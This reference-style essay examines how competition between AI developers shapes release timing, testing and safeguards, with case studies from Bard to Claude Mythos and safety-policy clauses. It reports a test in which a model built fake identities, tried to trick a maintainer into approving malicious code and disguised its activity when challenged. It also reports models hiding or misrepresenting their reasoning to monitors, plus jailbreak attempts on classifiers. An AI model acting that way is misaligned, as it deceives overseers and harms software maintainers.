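# Competitive pressure and the decision to deploy AI

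## Who decides to deploy an AI system

A deployment decision covers whether and when an organisation puts an AI system to use, for whom, and with what safeguards. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, make the decisions that attract the most attention. They build general-purpose AI models and compete for the same customers, investors and researchers. A company that releases a system early may expose the public to faults it had no time to find, but if it waits, it may lose its market to a rival that tested less. Executives, regulators and critics disagree about how much this competition explains these decisions and how far it excuses anyone when a release goes badly.

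*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026), a law review article, describes "a fierce race to win market share" in software that can operate a computer on its user's behalf. Anthropic released such a system in late 2024, Google built a prototype at about the same time, and OpenAI released Operator on January 23, 2025. Dates this close together suggest a race, but they can't show whether any of the three companies would have waited if it had no competitors, which is much of what makes the subject difficult.

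### One product, several decisions

Suppose a company, Tilbury, builds Clerk, an AI system that reads a business's invoices and pays them. Tilbury has at least six choices to make in launching Clerk, although people would speak of "the launch" as one event.

Tilbury can let its own accounts department use Clerk, its AI system for paying invoices. This is already deployment, because Clerk is spending real money, though outsiders who might object have no way of knowing about it. Tilbury can offer Clerk to a limited group, say twenty customers who accept a cap on payments, or release it to any business that wants to buy it. It must also decide how long to test Clerk. Six more weeks might reveal a fault that makes Clerk pay the same invoice twice, or might reveal nothing, and Tilbury can't know which in advance. It must choose safeguards, such as requiring a person to approve any payment above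 $500, and each one makes Clerk slower and slightly less attractive to buyers. If something goes wrong later, Tilbury must decide whether to withdraw Clerk, and by then some customers will have laid off the staff who used to pay their bills.

A company can make these choices independently. Tilbury could release on the same day as a competitor and keep the $500 rule, or release months later without it. A complaint that a company "rushed" is therefore hard to assess until the critic specifies which choice they mean.

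Tilbury is the developer, the company that builds the AI model. A building firm that buys Clerk to pay its suppliers is a deployer, an organisation that uses an AI system in its own business. Tilbury is both when its own accountants use Clerk. Suppose Tilbury lets customers change Clerk's approval limit, and the building firm raises it from $500 to $50,000. If Clerk then pays a forged invoice for $40,000, both companies made choices that allowed the payment. Real products often involve more parties. *AI Agents are not ready*, a paper on US agency law, lists trainers, hosts, application developers and users among those who jointly shape what such a system does.

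### What a rival changes

Suppose a second company, Marsden, has a similar product, and each company can test for six months or six weeks. If both take six months, they split the market and sell a reliable product. If only one cuts its testing, it launches first and takes most of the customers. If both cut their testing, they still split the market, but with a product that neither fully trusts. Whatever Tilbury expects Marsden to do, it does better by cutting its testing. Marsden reasons the same way, so both cut, and both end up worse off than if neither had.

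Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, after a story in which police question two suspects separately and offer each a lighter sentence for informing on the other. Each suspect does better by informing, whatever the other does, but if both inform, they serve longer than if both had kept quiet.

When companies reason like this about one safeguard after another, they enter a race to the bottom, in which each cuts safeguards because its rivals do or might, and all end up with less safety than they would have preferred. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) describes how companies could keep reducing what they spend on responsible development until winning was barely worth it to the winner, even after counting every first-mover advantage. A first-mover advantage is the extra gain from releasing before a rival. The paper's examples are a better reputation, an early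 hold on data, hardware and skilled staff, and customers who would find it costly to switch. The pressure to cut safeguards therefore depends heavily on the size of this advantage. If a business could swap Clerk for Marsden's product in an afternoon, a lead of a few weeks would be worth little, and Tilbury would have less reason to give up testing for it.

The dilemma also assumes that cutting safeguards benefits a company whatever its rival does, which is sometimes false. Suppose Marsden publishes its test results and customers start asking Tilbury for the same. Tilbury will probably publish too. This is a race to the top, in which rivals copy each other's safeguards because staff, customers or the public reward them. BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a think tank's commentary on the report of that name, describes AI developers as under pressure both to deploy and to avoid the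 damage a harmful system would do to their reputation. Which pressure is stronger is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between two products of the same company.

Some harm falls on people outside the market. If Clerk fails to pay a small roofing supplier, and the roofer can't pay its workers that month, the workers' loss is an externality, meaning a cost that the decider doesn't consider because it falls on people outside the decision. Competition may make externalities worse, but it doesn't create them, and it is easily blamed for carelessness that a monopolist would also have shown. Even with no competitors, Tilbury would have had little reason to think about the roofer's workers.

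### The firm as the one who chooses

A strategic actor chooses between courses of action based on what it expects others to do. In the story so far, that actor seems plainly to be Tilbury, and economists usually model a firm this way, as a single rational actor that pursues profit. The computer scientist Benjamin Kuipers has argued that corporations already meet a leading AI textbook's definition of an intelligent agent, since they solve problems and decide how best to reach their goals (Kuipers (2012), in *An existing, ecologically-successful genus of collectively intelligent artificial creatures*).

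List and Pettit (2011) argue in *Group agency* that group agents really exist, over and above the individuals who compose them. On their view, "Tilbury wants the spring market" is more than shorthand for what its directors want. The philosopher Christian List gives the core of the argument in a later paper, *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*. He defines an agent as something that represents how things are, has aims for how they should be, and can act on the two together. If social scientists cannot explain what a firm does without treating it as an agent, they have a provisional reason to think it is one. The argument doesn't extend to every group. Pedestrians who happen to share a street are not a group agent, and neither are workers on strike, who act together but remain separate agents.

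Formal results about voting support the case, and the Clerk example shows how. Tilbury's rules provide for release once the board finds that Clerk passed its tests, its safeguards hold and the support staff can cope. Three directors vote on each point.

| | Passed its tests? | Safeguards hold? | Support can cope? | Ready for release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Director B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
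| Director C | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Board, by majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, under the rules |

Each point passes by two votes to one, so Tilbury releases a product that none of its directors thinks is ready. It is accurate to say that the company decided to release the product, but not that the directors wanted to.

List thinks a company can also be responsible as a body, provided it can judge its options as right or wrong, has the information to do so and controls what it does. Many companies have compliance departments and ethics committees for roughly this purpose. The business ethicist Manuel Velasquez disagrees. According to *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026), he holds that actions always originate in a corporation's members and that a corporation has intentions only in an "as if" sense. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) similarly traces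 corporate decisions back to human agents and shareholders, and warns that legal personality can obscure responsibility as well as clarify it. Velasquez could fairly say of the table above that people wrote the voting rule, and that any of the three directors could have looked at the last column and objected.

The two sides are closer in practice than this suggests, because List also holds individuals responsible when they knowingly carried out a decision, authorised it or designed the organisation that made it. List accepts that a group agent may contain lasting conflicts and power struggles, and Tilbury would have both. Its sales staff earn commission, its engineers are called when Clerk fails at night, and its investors want revenue before the money runs out. Some of these people can use Marsden's release date to support what they already wanted. For example, a sales director who had always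 wanted to ship in March can now argue that competition requires it.

### The AI system as the one who chooses

Kolt treats chatbots and image generators as tools because people decide whether to use one, pick the model and set it a narrow task. Treating an AI system as a tool means attributing its effects to whoever uses or supplies it. Kolt describes AI agents, which pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision, as "not mere tools, but actors". In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) go further and place some AI systems beside people, the state and enterprises as a fourth actor in society. They base this claim on what the systems do, such as screening job applicants or executing trades with minimal human involvement, so it requires no view about whether the systems are conscious.

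Fourie describes a cybersecurity test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which Anthropic's then unreleased model Mythos 5 researched the people who maintained some software, created several fake identities and tried to trick one maintainer into approving malicious code. When challenged, it altered its earlier activity to look harmless. Those steps depended on how another party was likely to react, so the model fit the definition of a strategic actor rather well while it was taking them. But people had built it, given it a goal and started the test. It chose how to pursue the goal but had no part in deciding whether anyone should run it. The same is true of AI systems in most deployment decisions, though it becomes less clear once a company lets AI agents release software or set prices on its behalf.

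The word "agent" makes this harder to discuss because it has different meanings in computer science and law. In computer science, a rational agent is a system that selects the action it expects to score best on some measure of performance, given what it has perceived and what it already knows. In law, an agent is a person or body with authority to act for another, the principal. Both must consent, the principal keeps a right of control, and the agent owes duties such as loyalty. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential 2006 summary of US common law, excludes software from this role and describes computer programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026), by a lawyer and a computer scientist, also treats AI agents as "fundamentally software". An engineer can therefore be right to call Clerk an agent even if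 a judge rightly considers it a tool.

If the building firm says "Our agent paid the forged invoice," the sentence is true in the technical sense of "agent". A listener who takes the word in its legal sense will wrongly suppose that somebody other than the firm accepted a duty, broke it and might owe compensation. This misreading could favour the firm, since a principal is generally not liable for what an agent does outside its authority, as the legal scholar Simon Chesterman points out in a passage that Kolt quotes. The law may change. Kolt notes that the *Restatement* limits its rule with the words "at present" and cites a single article in support, and that scholars remain divided.

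### Competition as the one that chooses

Suppose Tilbury's chief executive refuses to cut testing, and the board appoints someone who will. Or suppose the board backs the refusal, and customers leave for a third company that has already shipped. A poorly tested product reaches the market whoever is in charge at Tilbury. Some writers conclude that the real cause is a competitive process that no one controls. The AI researcher Andrew Critch has imagined the end point of this process as a "production web" of automated companies.

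By List's definition, a market is not an agent, because it has no picture of the world and no aims. It could still be the better explanation of what happened, but it can't be held responsible, just as a hurricane, in List's example, can't be held responsible for the enormous damage it does. If competition truly left companies no choice, there might be nobody to answer for the result, which is a reason to be careful when a company makes this claim about itself. A rough way to check the claim is to compare companies under similar pressure. If they behaved differently, they had some room to choose. Competition looks much more like the cause if they all behaved alike and the ones that once held out have lost their customers.

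### Questions to ask of any case

A useful account of who made a deployment decision specifies the decision, such as how long to test the system or how widely to make it available, and whether the developer or the deployer made it. It also identifies the people who made the decision, as far as the record allows. If an AI system selected some of the steps, the account should separate those from the decision to deploy the system.

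Nobody can directly observe what a company would have done without rivals. The closest substitutes are the company's plan before its rival moved and the behavior of similar companies under less pressure. A company that would have ignored the harm from deployment anyway, because it fell on outsiders, can't blame competition for all of it.

For showing that competition influenced a decision to deploy an AI system, a dated internal message about a rival's launch is better evidence than an interview given a year later. Public statements need particular care because a company may blame competition to excuse a hasty release, or deny its influence to look careful. Economic models and experiments can establish that rivalry is able to affect such decisions, but not that it affected one company's decision in a particular month.

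Sometimes nobody is held responsible for a serious harm, or the responsibility assigned falls short of it. The ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in the English Channel in 1987, and almost two hundred people died. An inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the ferry company, but the long legal proceedings that followed produced no finding of responsibility that seemed to match the harm. List calls such a shortfall a responsibility gap and proposes closing it by holding the company itself responsible alongside the individuals who played a part. If Clerk caused a serious loss, this would mean examining both Tilbury, which made the approval limit adjustable, and the building firm that raised it to $50,000.

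## Releases timed against a rival, and one held back

Google's Bard and OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 all came out close to a rival's launch. The timing suggests that competition drove these releases but doesn't prove it. In April 2026, Anthropic chose not to sell Claude Mythos Preview to the general public, although it was already using the model itself. For some of these decisions, internal messages obtained by journalists or accounts from staff provide better evidence than the launch dates.

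| Product | What a rival was doing | Decision | Known testing beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard | OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022 | Announced February 6, 2023 | Staff trials, length unclear |
| OpenAI's GPT-4o | Google's developer conference was due to open on May 14, 2024 | Released May 13, 2024 | One week for tests of catastrophic risk |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.2 | Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025 | Released December 11, 2025 | Several weeks with selected customers |
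| Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview | No rival had released a model with similar hacking skills | Withheld from general release April 7, 2026 | Six weeks of use inside Anthropic, plus outside testers |

### Google's answer to ChatGPT

ChatGPT was an immediate success and an obvious threat to Google, whose business depends on its search engine. Google's management reportedly declared a "code red". Fortune (2023) reported that chief executive Sundar Pichai announced a test launch of a chatbot called Bard on February 6, 2023. Microsoft, which had just invested $10 billion in OpenAI, presented a chatbot for its own search engine the next day. Roth, writing in The Verge, described Google's announcement as an attempt to announce before Microsoft did.

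Reports about Google's internal plans, as well as the timing of releases, suggest that competition played a role. CNBC, which had obtained internal Google documents, described Atlas, a project in the company's cloud unit, as a "code red" effort to respond to ChatGPT. According to The Decoder's summary of a Bloomberg report, sources said that Google's teams had to add generative AI within months to every major service with more than a billion users.

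Bard is also unusually good evidence of what a company would have done without its rival. It ran on LaMDA, a language model that Google already had and that made headlines in 2022 when an engineer called it "sentient". Google had not offered the public a general chatbot built on LaMDA when ChatGPT appeared, but it announced Bard within ten weeks. The company's technology and management were much the same as before, so without ChatGPT it would probably have waited.

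ChatGPT's success threatened Google, but it also showed that huge numbers of people wanted a chatbot and would put up with its mistakes. Even a monopolist might have sped up after learning that. But Google called the situation an emergency, which companies don't usually do when they have merely discovered a promising market.

Competition changed the timing of Google's launch, but it is harder to say whether it changed how carefully Google tested. CNBC reported that Google had asked more employees to help with testing in the weeks before the announcement. *Google CEO Asks for Help With AI Chatbot Bard in Leaked Memo* (Torres, 2023) reports that after the announcement, Pichai asked staff to spend two to four hours each testing Bard. Google opened Bard to the public in March, so the early announcement left some time for this work. *Google's Bard Launch*, an article on the website of the software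 company remio, makes a more serious charge. It says former employees later described how Google bypassed its safety and ethics reviews to meet deadlines. If true, that would be the most important fact in the case, but it needs a firmer source.

Reuters reported a factual error by Bard, and according to remio, Google's parent company, Alphabet, lost more than $100 billion of its market value that day. Roth wrote that staff called the launch "rushed" and "botched" on internal message boards. The fall in the share price looks like a penalty for haste, which would give companies a reason to take more care. But investors may also have concluded that Google was behind, which would have given Pichai a reason to hurry even more.

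### GPT-4o and the week of testing

OpenAI released GPT-4o, a model that handles speech and images as well as text, the day before Google's annual developer conference opened. The fullest account of how OpenAI tested it is a Washington Post investigation, reprinted in the Sun Journal. OpenAI had recently adopted a safety framework, a published policy on which risks would make it add safeguards, delay or stop. GPT-4o was the first big chance to apply it.

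Three people familiar with the matter told the Post that members of the safety team felt pressure to rush the new tests because OpenAI's leaders had set a launch date in May. "We basically failed at the process," one of them said. The testers did the evaluations in one week, and OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before the testing began.

A member of the team responsible for the tests, also speaking anonymously, gave the Post a more favorable account. He said a week had been enough to complete them, though the timing was "squeezed". He had seen the problem coming in April and had agreed with senior executives that if the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that his team had already tested. The team held rehearsals for weeks and booked evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. It also warned the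 advisory group that reviews such results to expect little time. An OpenAI spokesperson, Lindsey Held, denied that the company had cut corners and said it had held back some multimedia features for more safety work.

OpenAI had a fallback plan in case the tests went badly, which makes the story less damning than the party suggests. But the plan was to change the model and keep the release date, which shows that the leaders regarded the date as fixed.

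The claim that OpenAI chose the date because of a rival comes from later lawsuits, not from the Post's article. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old who had killed himself after months of conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI in California. They allege that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, moved the launch up to May 13 when he learned that Google would present new models on May 14, and that this cut months of planned safety testing to a week. Seven more suits in November 2025 made similar allegations. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Raine's death.

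The allegation about Google may well be true. Google had announced in March when its conference would be held, so OpenAI's leaders could easily have planned around it. But a company can also choose a date to draw publicity away from a rival without shortening any test, and a complaint contains claims that the plaintiffs have yet to prove. A dated message in which someone moved the launch because of Google would confirm the allegation, and litigation is one of the few ways outsiders can obtain one. For now, the evidence shows that a deadline compressed the testing, but only suggests that Google's plans set that deadline.

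The hurried week is also hard to connect to the deaths because the tests in the Post's account were for catastrophes, which OpenAI defined as hundreds of billions of dollars in damage or severe harm to many people. The suits concern long conversations with individual users in distress. Another month spent testing whether GPT-4o could help build a bioweapon would probably not have revealed how it talked to a suicidal teenager. To link the launch date to the harm, the plaintiffs would have to show that OpenAI also dropped tests of such conversations because of the hurry, or that it would have run them if it had waited.

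### GPT-5.2 and OpenAI's own code red

Three years after ChatGPT's release, Google and OpenAI had switched positions. Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025 and offered it across many of its products on the first day. About two weeks later, on December 1, Altman declared a code red in a memo to his staff. "We are at a critical time for ChatGPT," he wrote, in a passage Fortune (2025) quoted from The Information, a technology news site. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) reported that he also called for a "surge" of work on ChatGPT and told staff to delay advertising and autonomous agents. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 ten days after the memo and less than a month after GPT-5.1.

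The memo gave instructions, so it shows that competition changed how OpenAI used its staff and computers. The clearest effect on deployment was to delay the advertising and the agents.

Accounts differ on whether the pressure also led OpenAI to release GPT-5.2 early. Briefly's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 'code red' response to Google is coming next week*, a digest of a Verge story, quotes the Verge's reporter as hearing that OpenAI had planned the release for later in December but moved it up to December 9 because of competitors. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, told reporters on launch day that the code red had helped but was "not the reason it is coming out this week in particular", and that the company had worked on the model for many months. *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind* (Kahn, 2025) reports that customers had been trying the model for several weeks,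 so it must have existed before the memo.

Most of Simo's defense is compatible with The Verge's report, because a model can take months to develop and still be released two weeks early. The two accounts conflict only on the choice of week, and The Verge's seems somewhat more likely. Its reporter predicted the launch date in advance and was off by only two days, whereas Simo was speaking when no executive would want a new product to look like a panicked reply to Google.

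The phrase "code red" is weaker evidence than it seems. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said that the company had declared several to get everyone to concentrate on one thing (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Has Declared ‘Code Red’ Multiple Times, Executive Says*, 2025). This memo is useful for its details.

Moving a launch by a week or two doesn't necessarily make it less safe. *OpenAI fires back at Google with GPT-5.2 after ‘code red’ memo* reports that some employees asked for a later date so they could improve the model, but those improvements may not have concerned safety. Simo said that OpenAI had followed its safety protocols and that the model did better on measures such as self-harm and emotional reliance. Competition probably changed the date of this release, but nothing in these accounts shows that it weakened the safeguards.

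Windows Central's *Gemini 3 launch had less of an impact on ChatGPT* later reported that Gemini 3 had hurt ChatGPT less than Altman feared, and that OpenAI was looking to end the code red in January. Altman had delayed two products and probably hurried a third because he overestimated the threat. Decisions like this depend more on what executives believe about a rival at the time than on the rival's actual strength.

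### Claude Mythos, withheld and then released

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic published a system card (a developer's report on a model's abilities and safety tests) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not intend to sell generally. The model could find and exploit "zero-day" vulnerabilities, flaws unknown to the software's makers, in major operating systems and web browsers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) gives this ability as the main reason for restricting the model, since the same skill that helps defenders find and fix flaws also helps attackers find them and break in.

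Anthropic gave access to the model through a program called Project Glasswing. The *Project Glasswing* page lists eleven launch partners, including Apple, Cisco, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and mentions over 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. Two of the launch partners, Google and Microsoft, compete with Anthropic in AI. Participants could use the model only for cybersecurity. Anthropic gave them up to $100 million in free credits, after which they paid $25 per million tokens (word fragments) sent and $125 per million received.

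Anthropic's staff got access first. The company began widespread internal use on February 24, six weeks before the announcement, after a 24-hour review of whether the model might damage its systems. It had never held such a review before. Anthropic also approved a limited release but decided against a general one.

Anthropic noted in the system card that its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, did not require it to withhold the model. The company's leaders therefore made the decision themselves, while facing much the same competitors as OpenAI's leaders. This is fairly strong evidence against the idea that competition leaves a developer no choice.

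It is less clear how much Anthropic gave up by holding Mythos back. When it announced the model, it estimated that a rival would need another six to 18 months to release one with similar hacking skills, according to Axios in *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). A company that thinks it is a year ahead gives up little by waiting a few months. Anthropic could also charge large organizations for access in the meantime, and describing a model as too dangerous for general release is good publicity. These advantages don't mean the danger was invented. The programmer Simon Willison thought the restriction sounded necessary, as he wrote in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026).

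The lead shrank within weeks. A week after the announcement, OpenAI introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, also only for vetted users (*OpenAI Counters Anthropic’s Mythos With GPT-5.4-Cyber Launch*, MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East). At the end of April, the UK's AI Security Institute published results for another OpenAI model, GPT-5.5. It completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network in two of ten attempts, compared with three of ten for Mythos, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-5.5 did better than Mythos on a range of shorter hacking exercises. The security expert Bruce Schneier pointed out that GPT-5.5, unlike Mythos, was generally available (Schneier 2026, *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities*). Axios added that the public version had strict guardrails and that OpenAI loosened them only for vetted defenders.

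OpenAI released restricted versions with a limit much like Anthropic's, which looks like a small race to the top. But it also sold a general model, which Anthropic had declined to do, and relied on guardrails to contain it.

Anthropic did the same on June 9, nine weeks after its refusal, releasing Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to its existing partners. They are the same model with different safeguards. In Fable 5, separate AI systems called classifiers detect requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or copying the model, and pass them to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic said in its launch post that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. It had paid outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, a way to get past the safeguards in general, and they had found none in over 1,000 hours.

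Anthropic faced competition when it released the model, but the evidence doesn't show whether OpenAI's progress brought the release forward. GPT-5.5 had caught up, and Anthropic had confidentially filed to sell shares to the public just over a week earlier, as Nolan (2026) noted in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*. Dianne Penn, a product executive at Anthropic, told Nolan that the company was releasing the model because it felt more confident in its guardrails. Executives can be expected to say that, but an earlier statement by Anthropic supports her account. In April, before GPT-5.5 had caught up, the company said it hoped to release models of this class once it had strong enough safeguards, and by June it had built new ones. No internal message about OpenAI or the share sale is available to show whether either affected the timing.

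Anthropic acknowledged that it wanted to release Fable 5 "as soon as we could" and so accepted classifiers it knew were too broad. As a result, Fable 5 did not answer most questions about biology and chemistry, including harmless ones. In this case, haste made the safeguards cruder, which frustrated legitimate researchers, whereas the usual worry is that haste makes safeguards weaker.

Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from both models. To comply, Anthropic disabled both models for every customer, according to *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a guide to the order by the law firm Greenberg Traurig. Anthropic restored the models with new safeguards on July 1, after a 19-day suspension (McCann, *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos*, 2026). It has kept the two-tier arrangement since then. In September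 it put Fable 5.1 on general sale and limited Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners (Axios, *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026).

### How long outside testers get

The week that OpenAI spent testing GPT-4o was an early sign of a wider move towards shorter safety testing. In April 2025 the Financial Times found that OpenAI was giving safety testers only days, sometimes less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* repeated one tester's comment that "this is when we should be more cautious, not less."

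Conditions in 2026 are similar or worse. Some outside testers told Axios that they now get days where they used to get weeks (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*). They often have to share a single connection to the model with other testers and soon reach its usage limits, so they can't make up for the lost time by running more tests at once. For example, the UK's AI Security Institute had what Anthropic called a "brief initial testing window" for Fable 5, and made progress toward a universal jailbreak in that time. With more time, it might have finished one before the launch. These accounts cover only some testers and some models, so they don't show what is typical across the industry.

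Competition is a plausible cause of the shorter testing periods but not the only one. Developers now release models far more often, partly because of rivalry, and an update that follows its predecessor by a month, as GPT-5.2 did, may not need six months of testing. Testing has also become more expensive because harder tests use more computing power. Outside testers also depend on developers' goodwill, and a developer without rivals could still give them little time or access. Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at the evaluation group METR, told Axios that testers "have to stay on their good side", and he attributed the short testing periods and limited access to this.

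### Models that staff want to keep inside

The question of holding models back returned on a larger scale in November 2026. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on accounts from more than two dozen people familiar with debates at the two companies. Both had unreleased models far more powerful than anything on sale, and many employees no longer believed the companies could release them safely. The models had proved hard to contain in internal tests, and the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or misrepresented it to the people monitoring them. Some staff wanted to reserve future models for internal use, while others wanted to stop training new ones.

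Researchers and employees also told Mills they feared executives would choose profits over safety. Mills had two dozen sources, which is a lot for a story of this kind, and the worry came up at both companies. But it is a prediction about executives' behavior and can't show that competition has already changed a decision. OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold back even at a cost, and pointed to a recent delay in training a model.

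The GPT-4o complaints reached the press two months after the launch, too late to affect it, whereas these came out while the companies could still change their decisions. Keeping a model internal may not solve the problem, though. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organization Apollo Research, has argued that a capable model with bad aims would do harm during training or internal tests, before any release. The competition would also continue, because a developer could still use its strongest model to build the next one faster than its rivals, and outsiders might not learn that the model existed.

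## Anthropic's changed safety policy and refused Pentagon contract

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, did not require it to hold back Claude Mythos in April 2026. Six weeks earlier, the company had given way to competition by rewriting the policy so that some of its promises to delay depended on what its rivals were doing. Within three days of that change, it resisted competitive pressure when it refused to let the US military use its models for two purposes, even though Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth had told its executives that he had other suppliers.

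### The old promise and the new one

Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 as a set of if-then commitments. If a model became capable enough to help someone make a biological weapon, for example, Anthropic would have to add stricter safeguards. The change log in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) describes the central promise as a "commitment not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards". According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, this meant Anthropic would pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

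The old promise already had an exception for rivals, but otherwise applied regardless of what they did. In a footnote added in October 2024, Anthropic said it might lower its safeguards if another developer reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent ones, because Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would then be small.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on February 24, separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Its own plans include keeping its current protections against chemical and biological misuse and publishing regular reports on the risks of its models. Its recommendations for the industry are more demanding, and Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". For example, a developer of AI that can automate AI research should be able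 to argue convincingly that even hackers working for a leading state couldn't cause a catastrophe by stealing the model.

An appendix adds three commitments that depend on competitors. The table lists them as of version 3.4, from July, and then a situation they don't cover. The first two commitments apply only to "highly capable" models.

| What Anthropic believes about its rivals | What it has promised to do |
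|---|---|
| Clear evidence that none will soon have such a model | Make a strong case that it has contained catastrophic risk, and delay until it can, or until it loses its lead |
| Strong evidence that all those with such a model, or about to have one, can make that case | Match or exceed their safety, and delay until it does |
| Strong evidence that one has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
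| One is close behind, and may not be able to show that its model is safe | No specific promise to delay |

The last row may well be the usual situation in a close race.

### How a rival's progress can end a delay

Under the clause about having a lead, Anthropic must delay development and deployment if it has, or will very soon have, a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one too. Roughly, a highly capable model is one that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or one that would double the pace of AI progress. The delay lasts until Anthropic can make a strong case that it has contained the risk, but it holds only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".

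Suppose Anthropic finishes such a model in March, can't yet show that the model wouldn't sabotage its safety research, and believes that OpenAI is a year behind. Anthropic has to wait. In May, OpenAI announces a model that is nearly as good. Neither the risk from Anthropic's model nor the evidence about it has changed, but the promise to delay no longer applies. Under the original policy, OpenAI's announcement alone would not have affected whether Anthropic had to wait.

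Anthropic might still choose to wait. In a note on version 3.1, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should, and it did delay training a model later in the year. But if it went ahead in May, it would not be breaking a commitment.

The clause also requires more evidence to start a delay than to end one. The promise applies only if Anthropic has clear evidence that it is ahead, but lapses once Anthropic stops believing that its lead is significant. A rival could therefore prevent the promise from ever applying by keeping its progress secret. Anthropic admits in the appendix that it will often lack the information it needs and will have to use its best judgment.

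Judging the size of a lead is difficult, and Anthropic overestimated its own with Mythos. The company also earns more if it doesn't wait, which gives the employees who estimate its lead a reason to see rivals as close.

### Similar clauses at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Ten months earlier, in its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, OpenAI had reserved the right to lower its safeguards in an area if another developer releases a system with dangerous capabilities but without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

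Google DeepMind was vaguer in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. It said some precautions do society little good unless all relevant developers take them, and that its adoption of the framework may depend on whether others adopt something similar. It set no test for deciding when others have done too little.

OpenAI's clause is stricter than Anthropic's in one respect, because it requires OpenAI to stay safer than the rival it is reacting to. It is also triggered by a rival's carelessness, whereas Anthropic's promise to delay can lapse merely because a rival has caught up. But OpenAI's minimum depends on how safe the rival is. If a competitor released a dangerous model with almost no safeguards, OpenAI could remove much of its own protection and still be safer, provided it judged that the overall risk would hardly change.

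Clauses like these can also trigger one another. If OpenAI lowers a safeguard because of a third company, Google DeepMind has one more rival without similar protection, and so one more reason to relax its own safeguards. This would be a race to the bottom even though every company followed its published policy.

### Whether stopping alone would help

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, defended the new policy in an interview with TIME. In remarks that Futurism quoted, he said that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models" and that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

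Anthropic argues in the policy itself that if a careful developer paused while others carried on with weak protections, the least careful ones would set the pace. The careful developer would also lose its ability to do safety research, so its pause could leave the world less safe. This argument is reasonable, but it depends on Anthropic being more careful than the companies that would overtake it. Executives at OpenAI could sincerely believe the same about their own company, and if both companies reason this way, neither will ever pause.

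Anthropic also concedes in the policy that the situation it describes "has not yet arisen". It made the change in February because it forecast that a careless competitor would one day make a pause pointless, not because a rival had forced it to.

Anthropic had other reasons besides competition for changing its policy. In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) said its tests could no longer show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it couldn't argue that the risk was low, but even an extensive laboratory trial had not shown that the risk was high. It also changed the policy because the federal government had done little about AI safety, and because some of the safeguards that the old policy might have required were more than any single company could achieve alone. Researchers at RAND, a think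 tank, had described the highest standard of security for AI models as "currently not possible".

A company with no rivals would have had the same trouble with testing and security, but it could have paused for years while people worked on them. Anthropic thought it couldn't wait that long, so competition probably explains why it changed its promise instead of preparing to keep it.

Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute and has long campaigned for AI regulation, blamed the companies for the race. He told Axios in *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* that they had spent years stalling any broad regulation, and that the race might not have escalated if they had pushed to turn their voluntary promises into law. Anthropic can answer part of this, since it says its policy helped inform laws in California, New York and the European Union. But Tegmark is right that AI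 companies are partly responsible for the race, since Anthropic's own models are among the reasons that OpenAI and Google hurry.

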